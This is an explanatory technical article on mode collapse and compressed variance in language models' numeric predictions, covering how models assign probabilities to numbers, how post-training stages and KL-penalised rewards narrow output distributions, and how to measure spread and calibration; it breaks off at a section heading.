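# Mode collapse and compressed variance in the numeric predictions of safety-tuned language models

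## How a language model produces a number, and what collapse means

Language models are programs that predict text, and people increasingly use them to produce numbers, such as essay grades, answers on a survey scale, ratings of symptom severity, and inflation forecasts. These numbers often vary less than the quantities they stand for. For example, essays of very different quality get similar grades, or a thousand simulated voters give nearly the same answer. Many researchers attribute this to the preference and safety training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They often call the reduced variation mode collapse, meaning that a model concentrates its output probability on one or a few answers when many are plausible.

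That explanation is hard to judge without knowing how a text predictor produces a number and what narrows when its numbers bunch together.

### From tokens to numbers

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, single digits or groups of digits. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The model produces numbers the same way, so it writes a grade of 7.5 one token at a time.

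The probability of a complete number therefore has to be calculated from the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a model that writes one digit per token rates an essay from 0 to 10, and gives the token "1" a probability of 0.05. That probability is shared between the scores 1 and 10, because the model may write "0" next. If it stops after the "1" with probability 0.2, and otherwise writes "0" and stops, the score 1 has a probability of 0.01 and the score 10 has a probability of 0.04.

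Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, applied this calculation to 18 lines of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), asking each for a random integer. For an integer n the formula is

P(n) = sum over spellings of n of [product of the token probabilities] × P(stop after the last token)

The sum over spellings is needed because "17" and "17" with a space in front are usually different tokens with very different probabilities. A researcher who scores only one of them gets a wrong result that looks plausible. Ansari also added up the probability of all valid answers, since a model may write a sentence instead of a bare number. Reasoning models are an extreme case. With its default settings, Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, assigns a probability of 0.99965 to a marker that opens a block of reasoning, so it almost never starts with a digit. Such a model still has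 a distribution over final numbers, but it is an average over all the reasoning texts the model might write first, which are far too many to enumerate.

Every prompt fixes a probability distribution over numbers, even if the user sees only one draw from it. The decoding settings control how that number is drawn. The most familiar setting is temperature. The software divides every logit by the temperature before it computes the probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, lower values sharpen it, and higher values flatten it. If a model splits its probability 60 to 40 between the scores 7 and 8, a temperature of 0.5 makes the split about 69 to 31, and a temperature of 0.1 makes it about 98 to 2. Temperature applies at every token, so its effect on a number that spans several tokens can't be calculated by rescaling the probabilities of the complete numbers once.

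Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the model in this example answers 7 every time. It would do the same if the split were 51 to 49, so a study that uses only greedy decoding cannot distinguish a nearly even split from a collapsed distribution. Greedy answers are also not perfectly repeatable. When Ansari ran the same models on two machines with different number formats, the greedy answers agreed in 117 of 125 conditions and differed in the other eight, because a tiny rounding difference can settle a near-tie.

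Decoding can make a distribution look narrower than it is, but it accounts for little of the narrowness seen in random integers between 1 and 30. Ansari compared full distributions with versions cut by nucleus sampling, a common setting that drops the least likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, the median total variation distance between the full and cut distributions was 0.035, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

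### Base models and the stages of post-training

Developers build an assistant in stages. The first, pretraining, produces a base model that has learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Where the text could continue in several ways, the model's training error is lowest when it gives each continuation a probability that matches how often it occurs.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. Preference tuning comes next and moves the model towards answers that people, or other models, rate more highly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare alternative answers, developers fit a reward model that predicts these judgments, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO),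 adjusts the language model so that its answers score well on the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. Many pipelines end with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Safety tuning teaches refusal, caution and harmlessness, often through examples in the instruction and preference data rather than in a separate stage.

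Most comparisons labeled "RLHF" are between a base model and a released assistant. The difference between the two reflects the combined effect of all these stages, including safety tuning, so the label names one stage without evidence that it caused the difference.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show how misleading this can be in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked three base models and their tuned counterparts to draw answers at random from simple distributions given in the prompt, such as a fair coin, and measured how far 200 draws fell from the target. In all three families the tuned model did worse on average. The total variation distance from the target rose by 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B, which had gone through RLHF, and by 0.26 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose public description mentions supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF. If that description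 is complete, RLHF cannot explain the Mistral result.

Researchers can separate the effects of the training stages only when a developer releases the intermediate checkpoints, as OLMo-2's developer did. Jang and colleagues measured a mean distance of 0.236 for the OLMo-2 base model, 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Instruction tuning and DPO contributed about equally to the increase. These results cover one model family on five small tasks, and the wider literature disagrees about which stage causes the loss of variety. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a comparison of answers from 105 models, cites one study that attributes the loss to preference optimisation and another that finds convergence already present after supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning does not always reduce variety, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes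 Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be too diverse or not diverse enough, depending on the model and the dataset, and that further fine-tuning brought both kinds closer to the target.

OLMo-2 has no separate checkpoint for safety tuning. A "safety-tuned" model has also had much other training, so it would take a different experiment to show that safety training caused a narrow distribution in its predictions.

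Differences in prompt format can also affect the comparison. Base models continue text, so researchers usually give them a pattern to complete, while assistants receive a request in a chat format and may begin with a polite phrase before the number. Ansari started the assistant's reply with "Answer: " so that both models had to give the number at the same point. Studies that omit this step measure the effects of format and training together.

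### Three kinds of spread

Suppose a model rates 100 essays on a scale from 0 to 10, and experienced teachers gave the same essays scores ranging from 2 to 10. "The model's scores vary too little" could mean several things.

Spread can mean how much the scores differ when someone submits the same essay with the same prompt twenty times. This within-prompt spread depends directly on the model's distribution over numbers and on the temperature.

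Spread could refer to how much the score changes from one essay to the next. This across-case spread is small if the model gives the best and worst essays almost the same mark.

Spread could also refer to the uncertainty a model states when asked for a range or for the probability of each possible score. The width of that answer is the stated spread, so "between 3 and 10" has a wider stated spread than "between 6 and 8".

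A model can lose any of these and keep the others. Under greedy decoding, an essay gets the same score on every run, so the within-prompt spread is zero, yet the scores for the 100 essays may still range from 2 to 10 and rank them exactly as the teachers did. A model that picks 6, 7 or 8 at random for every essay has plenty of within-prompt spread, but its average score is the same for every essay, so it doesn't distinguish better essays from worse ones. A model that answers 7 every time may still give a sensible distribution from 4 to 9 when asked for one.

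Researchers usually sample one score per essay. Across 100 essays, the spread of these scores combines real differences between essays with the randomness of each draw. Raising the temperature increases the spread without making the model any better at telling essays apart. To separate the two sources of variation, researchers need to score each essay several times.

Jang and colleagues found that a model's repeated answers can lose their spread while its description of the distribution keeps it. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. In 200 separate calls it answered A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it wrote 0.70 and 0.30. When they swapped the two percentages, its answer to the original instruction changed from A to B. Describing the distribution was easy here because the prompt already contained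 the proportions. But on 100 survey questions where the model had to supply the proportions itself, its descriptions still came closer to the real answers than its individual answers did when pooled.

Predictions can also vary too little from case to case. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tuned models whose ratings of translations cluster at particular values regardless of the input.

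Which loss matters depends on how the model is used. A school would want the same essay to get the same mark every time, so a small within-prompt spread is good for grading. In silicon sampling, a language model prompted with personas replaces human survey respondents. Each call is supposed to be a draw from the range of views held by people who fit the persona, so a model that always gives the most common view fails at the task.

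### Where the term "mode collapse" came from

The term "mode collapse" predates chat assistants. It comes from work on generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator in which one network turns random input into pictures and a second network tries to tell them from real ones. The paper that introduced the method, *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many different random inputs to the same output and no longer covers the variety of the data. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) treats "mode collapse" as another name for this. It adds that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, for example when a generator makes many pictures with the same colours or several views of the same dog. In the terms used above, this is closest to a loss of within-prompt spread, where many draws give few distinct results.

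Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by a researcher writing as janus, popularized the phrase "mode collapse" in discussions of language models. It compared davinci, an early OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, a tuned one. The tuned model gave almost the same non-committal answer each time it was asked "are bugs real?", often with more than 99% probability on each token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. A higher temperature did not restore variety in the answers about bugs, which hardly changed at 1.4 and became nonsense at 1.9.

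The post's original title, "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", wrongly attributed the collapse to RLHF. A correction at the top of the post reports evidence from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus changed the title, left the rest of the text as it was, and asked readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever it mentions RLHF as this model's training method.

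OpenAI later described how it had trained text-davinci-002. According to replies under the separate announcement, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, it used supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same account, and identifies the successor, text-davinci-003, as the one that OpenAI trained with RLHF. But Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, which nobody outside the company could check, text-davinci-002 may have picked up the effects of RLHF indirectly by training on their outputs.

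Other researchers at Conjecture gave the same prompt to text-davinci-003 in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, and the concentration on 97 did not appear. They also replaced davinci as the base model in the comparison, since readers had pointed out that text-davinci-002 descended from code-davinci-002 instead. Across four prompts, the base model was not consistently the least concentrated. This does not rule out RLHF as a cause of collapse, because the test covered few prompts and the programming interface showed only part of the probabilities. One commenter also objected that text-davinci-003 wrote much more uniform poetry than its predecessor. The researchers added that OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published afterwards, did show lower entropy (more concentrated probabilities) after RLHF. janus also still believed, based on other examples, that RLHF can cause collapse.

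The episode removes the best-known early example of collapse "due to RLHF". *The One-Word Census* repeated the attribution after it was corrected, crediting janus in July 2026 with the earliest account of mode collapse in RLHF-tuned models.

### Favoured numbers are not always in the middle

A collapsed distribution can be concentrated anywhere on the scale, including far from the centre, such as at 97 on a scale from 0 to 100. In tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random integer from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. Models from five other families favoured 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

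The base model's favourite number doesn't reliably predict the tuned model's. In all 15 pairs that Ansari compared, the tuned model's distribution was less uniform than the base model's, but the most probable integer between 1 and 30 went from 30 to 15 in one of Google's small Gemma models and from 12 to 14 in one of Meta's Llama models. A single model's favourite can also depend on the prompt. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, small changes to the prompt usually didn't change text-davinci-002's top choice, but an entirely different prompt often did, and the model was generally just as confident in the new choice.

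For ratings and forecasts, the position of the narrow peak therefore matters as well as its width. If a model gives nearly every essay an 8 and the teachers' average is 6, its scores are too similar and also two points too high, and their standard deviation alone does not show the second error. The position can also help identify the cause. A predictor with little information about each essay should give them all similar scores near the teachers' average, so lack of information does not explain a cluster two points above it.

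## Measuring the spread of predictions, and how much narrowing is correct

Someone guessing the heights of a thousand strangers, with no information about any of them, does best by guessing the average height every time. Those guesses correctly have no spread. Predictions should vary more when they are based on more information. Narrow predictions point to mode collapse only if they are narrower than the information behind them justifies, and a standard result in statistics shows how much spread is justified.

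### How much the best predictions vary

Let Y be the outcome, such as the mark a teacher gives an essay, and let X be everything the predictor has to go on. The law of total variance splits the variance of the outcome into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

Here E[Y | X] is the average outcome among cases with the same inputs. The explained variance is the variance of those averages, and the leftover variance is what remains among cases with identical inputs. Suppose the only input is whether an essay is short or long. Half the essays are short, with an average mark of 4, and half are long, with an average of 8. Within each group the marks have a standard deviation (SD) of 2. The explained and leftover variances are both 4, so the total variance is 8 and the marks have an SD of about 2.83.

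Under squared error, the best prediction for each essay is its group's average, 4 or 8. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proves this for groups of human respondents. The expected squared error of any predictor is a fixed minimum plus the average squared gap between its predictions and the group averages, so only a predictor that matches those averages reaches the minimum. The paper then treats language models as estimators of those averages, which the theorem does not establish.

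The best predictions for the essays have an SD of 2, and the marks have an SD of 2.83. The best predictions never vary more than the outcomes, because leftover variance cannot be negative. The two vary equally only when the inputs completely determine the outcome.

The size of the gap follows from the correlation r between prediction and outcome. Write m for the best prediction. The leftover Y − m averages zero at every value of m, so the covariance of m and Y is simply the variance of m. That gives

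r = Var(m) / (SD(m) × SD(Y)) = SD(m) / SD(Y)

The last expression is the SD ratio, the standard deviation of the predictions across cases divided by that of the true values. The ideal SD ratio therefore equals the correlation. In the essay example both are 0.71.

### The calibration slope

Real predictions rarely have the ideal spread. The calibration slope measures how far off they are. A researcher regresses the true values on the predictions P, and the slope comes out as

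slope = r × SD(Y) / SD(P) = r / SD ratio

With a slope of 1, cases whose predictions differ by one point have outcomes that differ by one point on average. With a slope of 2, the outcomes differ by two points, so the predictions are too compressed. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too spread out.

In this example, outcomes have an SD of 10 and predictions correlate with them at 0.6. The table shows the effect of scaling the same predictions up or down around a correct average, which doesn't change the correlation.

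| SD of predictions | SD ratio | Calibration slope | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always the average) | 0 | undefined | 100 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 73 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 64 |
| 8.5 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 70 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 80 |
| 12 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 100 |

An SD ratio below 1 does not by itself show mode collapse, because nearly every good predictor has one. The ideal SD here is 6, so predictions with an SD of 3 are too compressed and predictions with an SD of 8.5 are too spread out, even though both have SD ratios below 1. Matching the spread of the outcomes exactly raises the error from 64, its value at the ideal SD, to 80. At an SD of 12, the predictions are no better than guessing the average every time.

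This distinction affects how to interpret some published results. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, treat an SD ratio of 1 as the target. They had language models score the Big Five personality traits of about 677 Reddit users from their posts, and compared the scores with the users' self-reports. The SD ratio, averaged over the traits, was 0.383 to 0.412 for three frontier models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash). It was 0.523 for a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and 0.573 for Chiron, which they built by fine-tuning Qwen. They describe all five models as compressed.

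The correlations with the self-reports were lower still, between 0.13 and 0.34. Dividing each correlation by its SD ratio gives a slope below 1 for every model on every trait, from about 0.29 to 0.92, so all the scores were too spread out for predicting the self-reports. The frontier models had the narrowest scores and came closest to the right scale, with average slopes of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for Chiron and 0.4 for Qwen. These slopes are approximate because the correlations and SDs come from slightly different sets of users.

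The slope can also miss a loss of accuracy. If training made a model worse at telling cases apart, so that r fell from 0.6 to 0.3 and the SD of its predictions fell from 6 to 3, the slope would still be 1, but the error would rise from 64 to 91. A study therefore needs to report the correlation as well as the slope. The slope also stays the same if every prediction is too high or too low by the same amount.

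The slope does have one advantage when the true values are noisy, as self-reports are. Random error in the outcome lowers r and raises SD(Y) by the same factor, so the expected slope doesn't change. But it lowers the SD ratio, so a model's predictions can look more compressed just because the questionnaire is unreliable.

### Does generative output always regress to the mean?

In *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, Xie and Xie (2025) argue that narrowing is built into generative models. In their account, people differ in endless ways but a model has a finite number of parameters, so it has to treat similar cases alike and loses the individual variation that its parameters do not capture. Common decoding settings then narrow the output further. A journal version of the paper, *When artificial intelligence makes everything similar* (2026), is in press at the *Chinese Journal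 of Sociology*.

They tested this by having ChatGPT predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 people in the American National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979. When the prompt gave only age, race and gender, the predictions varied much less than the real incomes. They varied more when the prompt added each person's occupation and income in five earlier years, but they still regressed toward the mean.

An ideal predictor would show the same pattern. Age, race and gender explain little of the variation in income, so the best predictions from them fall in a narrow range, and their spread grows with each useful detail added. Judging whether ChatGPT narrowed its predictions too much therefore requires the correlation between predicted and real incomes at each level of detail, not just a comparison of their spreads.

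Xie and Xie use the law of total variance to explain why detailed prompts restore variance. They argue that more detail adds a lot of variance between descriptions and removes only a little within each one, so the total tends to rise. But the total variance of real incomes is fixed, so describing people in more detail only moves variance from within descriptions to between them. The same is true of a model that draws each income from the right distribution for its description. A model's total variance rises with detail only if its answers to the vaguer prompt lacked variation that exists among the people described. Leaving out that variation is correct when the model is giving a best guess, but it is a fault when the model is simulating an individual.

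The argument from finite parameters is weaker. A normal distribution has only two parameters, but it can be arbitrarily wide. Limited capacity restricts how well a model can distinguish between people, but it does not force the model's draws to be narrow.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) attributes bland output mostly to product choices: low temperature or greedy decoding, alignment pressures that favour generic phrasing, and uniform assistant prompts. Lin argues that homogenised output is not mathematically inevitable, because pretraining fits a whole conditional distribution, including rare continuations, and users see samples from it under particular settings. Lin recommends varying the prompts and decoding settings and reporting which ones a study used. The supporting figures concern accuracy more than variety. For example, retrieval improved GPT-4's factual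 accuracy on a question-answering test by 32.6 to 49.0%, which shows how much the surrounding system matters but is little evidence about the spread of numeric predictions.

The two accounts agree on decoding. Their disagreement about whether narrowing is inevitable mostly disappears once spread across cases is separated from spread across repeated draws from the same prompt. Best guesses must vary less across cases than the outcomes do, as Xie and Xie expect, but no comparable law narrows repeated draws, so Lin has the better argument there.

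### When predictions should have the full variance

In silicon sampling, the answers as a group should have the same average and SD as those of a real population, so best guesses are unsuitable. In the example with an outcome SD of 10, the outcomes have a variance of 100, but the ideal predictions have a variance of only 36. To restore the other 64, each simulated answer has to be a random draw from the answers that people with that description give.

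A simulator that did this perfectly would score poorly as a predictor. Its SD ratio would be 1, but its correlation with the real individuals' answers would fall from 0.6 to 0.36, the square of the original value. Its mean squared error would be 128, twice that of the best guesses and worse than guessing the average every time. The right SD ratio therefore depends on whether the model is used for prediction or simulation.

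Missing variance distorts the results of simulated surveys. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared simulated and human answers to two workplace questionnaires. For the median model, the standard deviation of answers to a single question was 0.55 times the human value on a work performance questionnaire and 0.47 times on a work engagement scale. The simulated answers also made the questionnaires look more reliable than they are. Under one test condition, Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently a set of questions measures one thing, was above the human value in 79% of the combinations of model and subscale.

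The paper attributes the higher alpha and correlations between questions to reduced variability, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because halving every respondent's distance from the average leaves both unchanged. Alpha and the correlations rise when the model loses a larger fraction of the variation specific to each question than of the variation the questions share. Suppose human answers have 0.5 units of shared variance and 0.5 units specific to each question, so that any two questions correlate at 0.5. If a model keeps 0.2 units of the shared variance and 0.1 of the specific variance, its SD ratio is 0.55 and the correlation rises to 0.67. This uneven loss fits better with the paper's other explanation, that a model treats a persona as one consistent tendency and applies it to questions that real people answer differently.

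Too little spread within groups also distorts simulated experiments. Researchers often measure a treatment's effect as the difference between two group means divided by the SD within the groups, so a simulation with the same difference but half the human SD doubles the apparent effect. Ye and colleagues make the same point about the inflated effects in their simulated experiments.

A third use combines model predictions with a small human sample. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) works out when this saves interviews. The method averages the predictions for a large group, then corrects that average using a smaller group with both human answers and predictions. If the predictions enter at full weight and vary too much relative to the human answers, the result is less precise than the human sample alone. With a very large number of predictions, this happens once the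 SD ratio exceeds twice the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, predictions with an SD ratio of 0.7 would reduce precision, even though they vary less than the human answers. In principle, choosing the best weight avoids this, because a weight of zero gives the human-only estimate.

### Measures of clustering

The SD ratio and the calibration slope describe differences across cases. To measure the spread of repeated answers to one prompt, researchers often use the share of answers at the most common value, or the entropy. Entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all possible answers, where p is the probability of each. It is zero when every answer is the same, and on a scale from 0 to 10 it reaches 3.46 bits when all eleven answers are equally likely.

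Kurtosis describes the shape of a distribution. It is the average fourth power of the distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and rare, distant values raise it. Some studies of machine scoring treat high kurtosis as a sign that scores cluster on favoured values. Four constructed distributions on a scale from 0 to 10 show why this interpretation can mislead.

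| Distribution of scores | SD | Largest share | Entropy (bits) | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% at 7, 1% at 4, 1% at 10 | 0.42 | 98% | 0.16 | 50 |
| 50% at 4, 50% at 8 | 2.00 | 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 50% at 6, 50% at 7 | 0.50 | 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| Equal shares from 0 to 10 | 3.16 | 9% | 3.46 | 1.78 |

Kurtosis is very high when a model's scores cluster on one value with a few exceptions. When the scores are split equally between two values, kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible, which is lower than for a model that uses the whole scale evenly. Kurtosis also stays the same when all the scores move proportionally closer to their average, so it cannot detect compression. It is undefined if every score is identical.

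Entropy and the largest share detect the clustering in both two-value distributions. But neither measure uses the distance between answers, so they cannot distinguish a model that alternates between 4 and 8 from a much more consistent one that alternates between 6 and 7. A small sample also makes a model look more concentrated than it is. Twenty draws can show at most 4.3 bits of entropy, while an even spread over the integers from 0 to 100 has 6.7.

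Researchers also need to compute these figures for each prompt separately, because pooling the answers mixes within-prompt spread with across-case spread.

### Comparing a distribution with its target

None of the measures of clustering shows whether the answers are right. Total variation distance compares the answers with a target distribution by halving the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It detects a peak in the wrong place as well as a missing tail, but it doesn't show whether the answers are too narrowly or too widely spread. Suppose the target puts 25% on 6, 50% on 7 and 25% on 8. A model that always answers 7 is at a distance of 0.5, and so is a model that spreads its answers evenly from 4 to 9. The measure also ignores how far the answers are from the target along the scale. If the right answer is always 8, a model that always answers 7 and a model that always answers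 0 both score 1, the maximum.

Sampling error adds to the measured distance. Over 200 draws, a perfect simulator would show an average distance of about 0.03 for a fair coin and about 0.27 for an even choice among 100 integers. A study that uses a scale with many values therefore needs many more draws, or direct access to the model's probabilities.

Forecasts need a different approach, since each event usually has only one outcome. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares a whole predicted distribution with that outcome. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the prediction and y is what happened,

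CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

A lower CRPS is better, and for a single-number prediction it equals the absolute error. A forecaster gets the lowest expected CRPS by reporting the true distribution, so false confidence and needless vagueness both raise the expected score. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be 5 or 9. Putting all the probability on 7 gives a CRPS of 2 whichever outcome occurs, while splitting it evenly between 5 and 9 gives 1.

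A poor CRPS can come from the wrong spread or the wrong center. In this example, a forecast split evenly between 7 and 11 has the right spread but is centered two points too high, and its average CRPS is also 2. To isolate spread, researchers can also check coverage, which means testing whether about 80% of outcomes fall inside the model's 80% intervals.

Pinball loss scores one quantile at a time. For the quantile at level q, the loss is q times the distance if the outcome is above the stated value, and (1 − q) times the distance if it is below. If a model gives 8 as its 90% quantile, the loss is 1.8 for an outcome of 10 and 0.2 for an outcome of 6. A model whose range is too narrow sets its high quantiles too low, so outcomes land above them too often and get the larger weight. Separate losses for low and high quantiles show which tail is wrong. CRPS doesn't show this, because it is twice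 the average pinball loss over all levels. The pinball loss at the median alone is half the absolute error, so it contains no information about spread. Pinball loss and CRPS are both in the units of the outcome, so they mean little without another forecast of the same events.

### Controls for a fair test

To show that post-training narrowed an assistant's predictions, a study needs to compare the assistant with the base model it was trained from. Ye and colleagues don't make this comparison. They attribute the narrower scores of the three frontier models to post-training and preference alignment, but what they call the "base model", Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is the starting point for Chiron and belongs to a different model family from all three. It is also probably an assistant itself, since the researchers report switching off reasoning in all the models for part of the evaluation.

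Even a comparison between the base and tuned versions of the same model needs a prompt that suits both. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of post-traumatic stress severity, based on interviews with 1,437 people who had responded to the World Trade Center attack, with the participants' own questionnaire scores. Without examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B had a correlation of 0.147 and an average error of 31.79 points, while the tuned version had 0.426 and 10.95. With examples, the base model improved to 0.346 and 15.49, and the tuned model had 0.430 and 15.93. The base model's large error without examples mostly reflects its difficulty with the request, so a study with only that test would have greatly overstated the effect of tuning.

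A supervised baseline, a conventional model trained on the same inputs with known outcomes, helps show how much spread the inputs justify. Researchers have used random forests this way for survey answers. Kaliosis and colleagues used a regression on text features from RoBERTa, a small language model, and got a correlation of 0.421 and an average error of 8.01. The tuned Llama model ranked people about as well, with a correlation of 0.426, but its average error was almost three points larger. The level or the scale of its scores was wrong, and reporting a calibration slope with the average error would help show which.

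The baseline gives only a lower bound on the available information, though, so a better model may justify more spread. Averaging the regression's predictions with GPT-5's raised the correlation to 0.565, higher than either alone, so each set of predictions left out some of the information in the interviews.

One prompt is not enough to characterise a model. Kaliosis and colleagues tested the tuned Llama model with eight versions of a prompt that requested a single severity score and gave no examples. The correlation stayed between 0.412 and 0.470, while the average error ranged from 7.80 to 12.34 points. The lowest error came from a prompt that described how scores were distributed. The baseline regression had learned this distribution from its training data, so a language model whose prompt omits it is at a disadvantage unrelated to mode collapse.

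Finally, researchers need to distinguish single draws from averages of several draws. The perfect simulator in the example above has an explained variance of 36 and a leftover variance of 64, so its single draws have an SD of 10 across cases. Averages of four draws per case have an SD of 7.2, and averages of sixteen have an SD of 6.3. The same model can therefore appear to have the full human variance or to be heavily compressed, depending only on how many answers the researcher averaged. Researchers can correct for this by estimating the variance within each case, dividing it by the number of draws, and subtracting the result from the variance of the averages. For four draws, this gives 52 − 64/4 = 36, which is the explained variance.

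Greedy decoding does not avoid the problem, because it returns the most probable number instead of the average. Suppose a model gives one essay a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and reverses the odds for another essay. The averages are 7.4 and 7.6, but the greedy scores are 7 and 8, five times as far apart. If the chances of an 8 are 10% and 40% instead, both greedy scores are 7, even though the averages are 7.1 and 7.4.

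More draws do not remove every error either. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), a study of language models as annotators, gives the expected squared error of an average of k predictions as

bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

where V is the variance of the error in a single prediction and γ is the correlation between the errors of any two. With no bias, V = 64 and γ = 0.25, the error falls from 64 for one prediction to 28 for four, and it never drops below 16. A study should therefore draw repeatedly from each of several prompts and report the variation between prompts separately from the variation within them.

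## How preference and safety training can narrow the output distribution

Pretraining encourages a model to keep some probability on rare answers, whereas preference tuning shifts probability towards answers that a reward model scores highly. Whether this narrows a distribution over numbers depends largely on which numbers get high scores.

### Reward alone leaves one answer

If training maximises only the average reward, any probability placed on a second-best answer lowers that average, so the optimal model always gives the best-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. A better reward model or a more thorough search for good answers would not prevent it, because even if both were perfect, the optimal model would still give only the best-scoring answer.

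Even a slight preference among raters can remove an answer from a model's output. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers that split human raters 51% to 49%. An accurate reward model scores the first answer slightly higher, and a language model that maximises this reward never gives the second.

Korbak and colleagues concede that users want only one answer for some tasks, such as translation and summarisation, but add that a full distribution is still useful because it shows how uncertain the model is. Users also want a single answer when they ask for an essay grade.

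### The KL penalty

Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is typically the model as it stood after instruction tuning. The objective becomes

average reward − β × KL(tuned ‖ reference)

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned probability to the reference probability, averaged over the tuned model's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. β sets the strength of the penalty. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025), the penalty is usually meant to stop the model from drifting into gibberish that scores well because of flaws in the reward model.

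This objective has an exact solution:

tuned(y) = reference(y) × exp(reward(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Substituting the definition of the KL divergence turns the objective into β log Z minus β times the divergence between the tuned model and the right-hand side of this formula. A divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so matching them is optimal.

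Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by β, its odds relative to that answer are e (about 2.7) times what they were in the reference model.

The formula describes the model that perfect training would produce, which real runs may not reach. Developers often stop early, leaving the tuned model somewhere between the reference model and this target.

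### A worked example with normal distributions

The following example is constructed, and its numbers do not come from any real model. A reference model answers a question on a numeric scale, and its answers to that one prompt follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and an SD of 10. The reward is highest at 50 and falls off with the squared distance:

reward(y) = −(y − 50)² / (2s²)

Dividing the reward by β and exponentiating gives another bell curve, with variance βs². Multiplying two bell curves adds their precisions (the inverses of their variances). If the original variance is 100 and βs² is 25, the tuned distribution has a precision of 1/100 + 1/25 = 0.05. Its variance is then 20 and its SD is about 4.5, less than half the original SD of 10.

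If the reward peaks at 60 instead, the SD is still 4.5, but the mean moves to 58. This is the average of the two centres weighted by precision, 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 60, since the reward's curve has four times the precision of the reference. The table includes some other rewards.

| Reward for the answer y | Tuned mean | Tuned SD |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every y | 50 | 10 |
| Peak at 50, βs² = 25 | 50 | 4.5 |
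| Peak at 60, βs² = 25 | 58 | 4.5 |
| Rises by 0.08β for each point | 58 | 10 |
| Lowest at 50, rising as (y − 50)² / (2s²), βs² = 200 | 50 | 14.1 |

Reward maximisation with a KL penalty has no fixed effect on spread. A linear reward moves the mean to 58 and leaves the SD at 10, while a reward that favours extreme answers widens the distribution. Two training runs that shift the average by the same amount can therefore affect the SD quite differently.

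A linear reward that favours higher scores in general, with no preference for a particular score, can still compress scores at the top of the scale. If it moved the centre of the bell curve to 100 on a scale that stops at 100, only the lower half of the curve would remain, with a mean of 92 and an SD of 6.0.

A weaker penalty also narrows the distribution. Cutting β to a tenth of its value in the second row of the table would reduce the SD from 4.5 to 1.6.

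### Where the reward gets its shape

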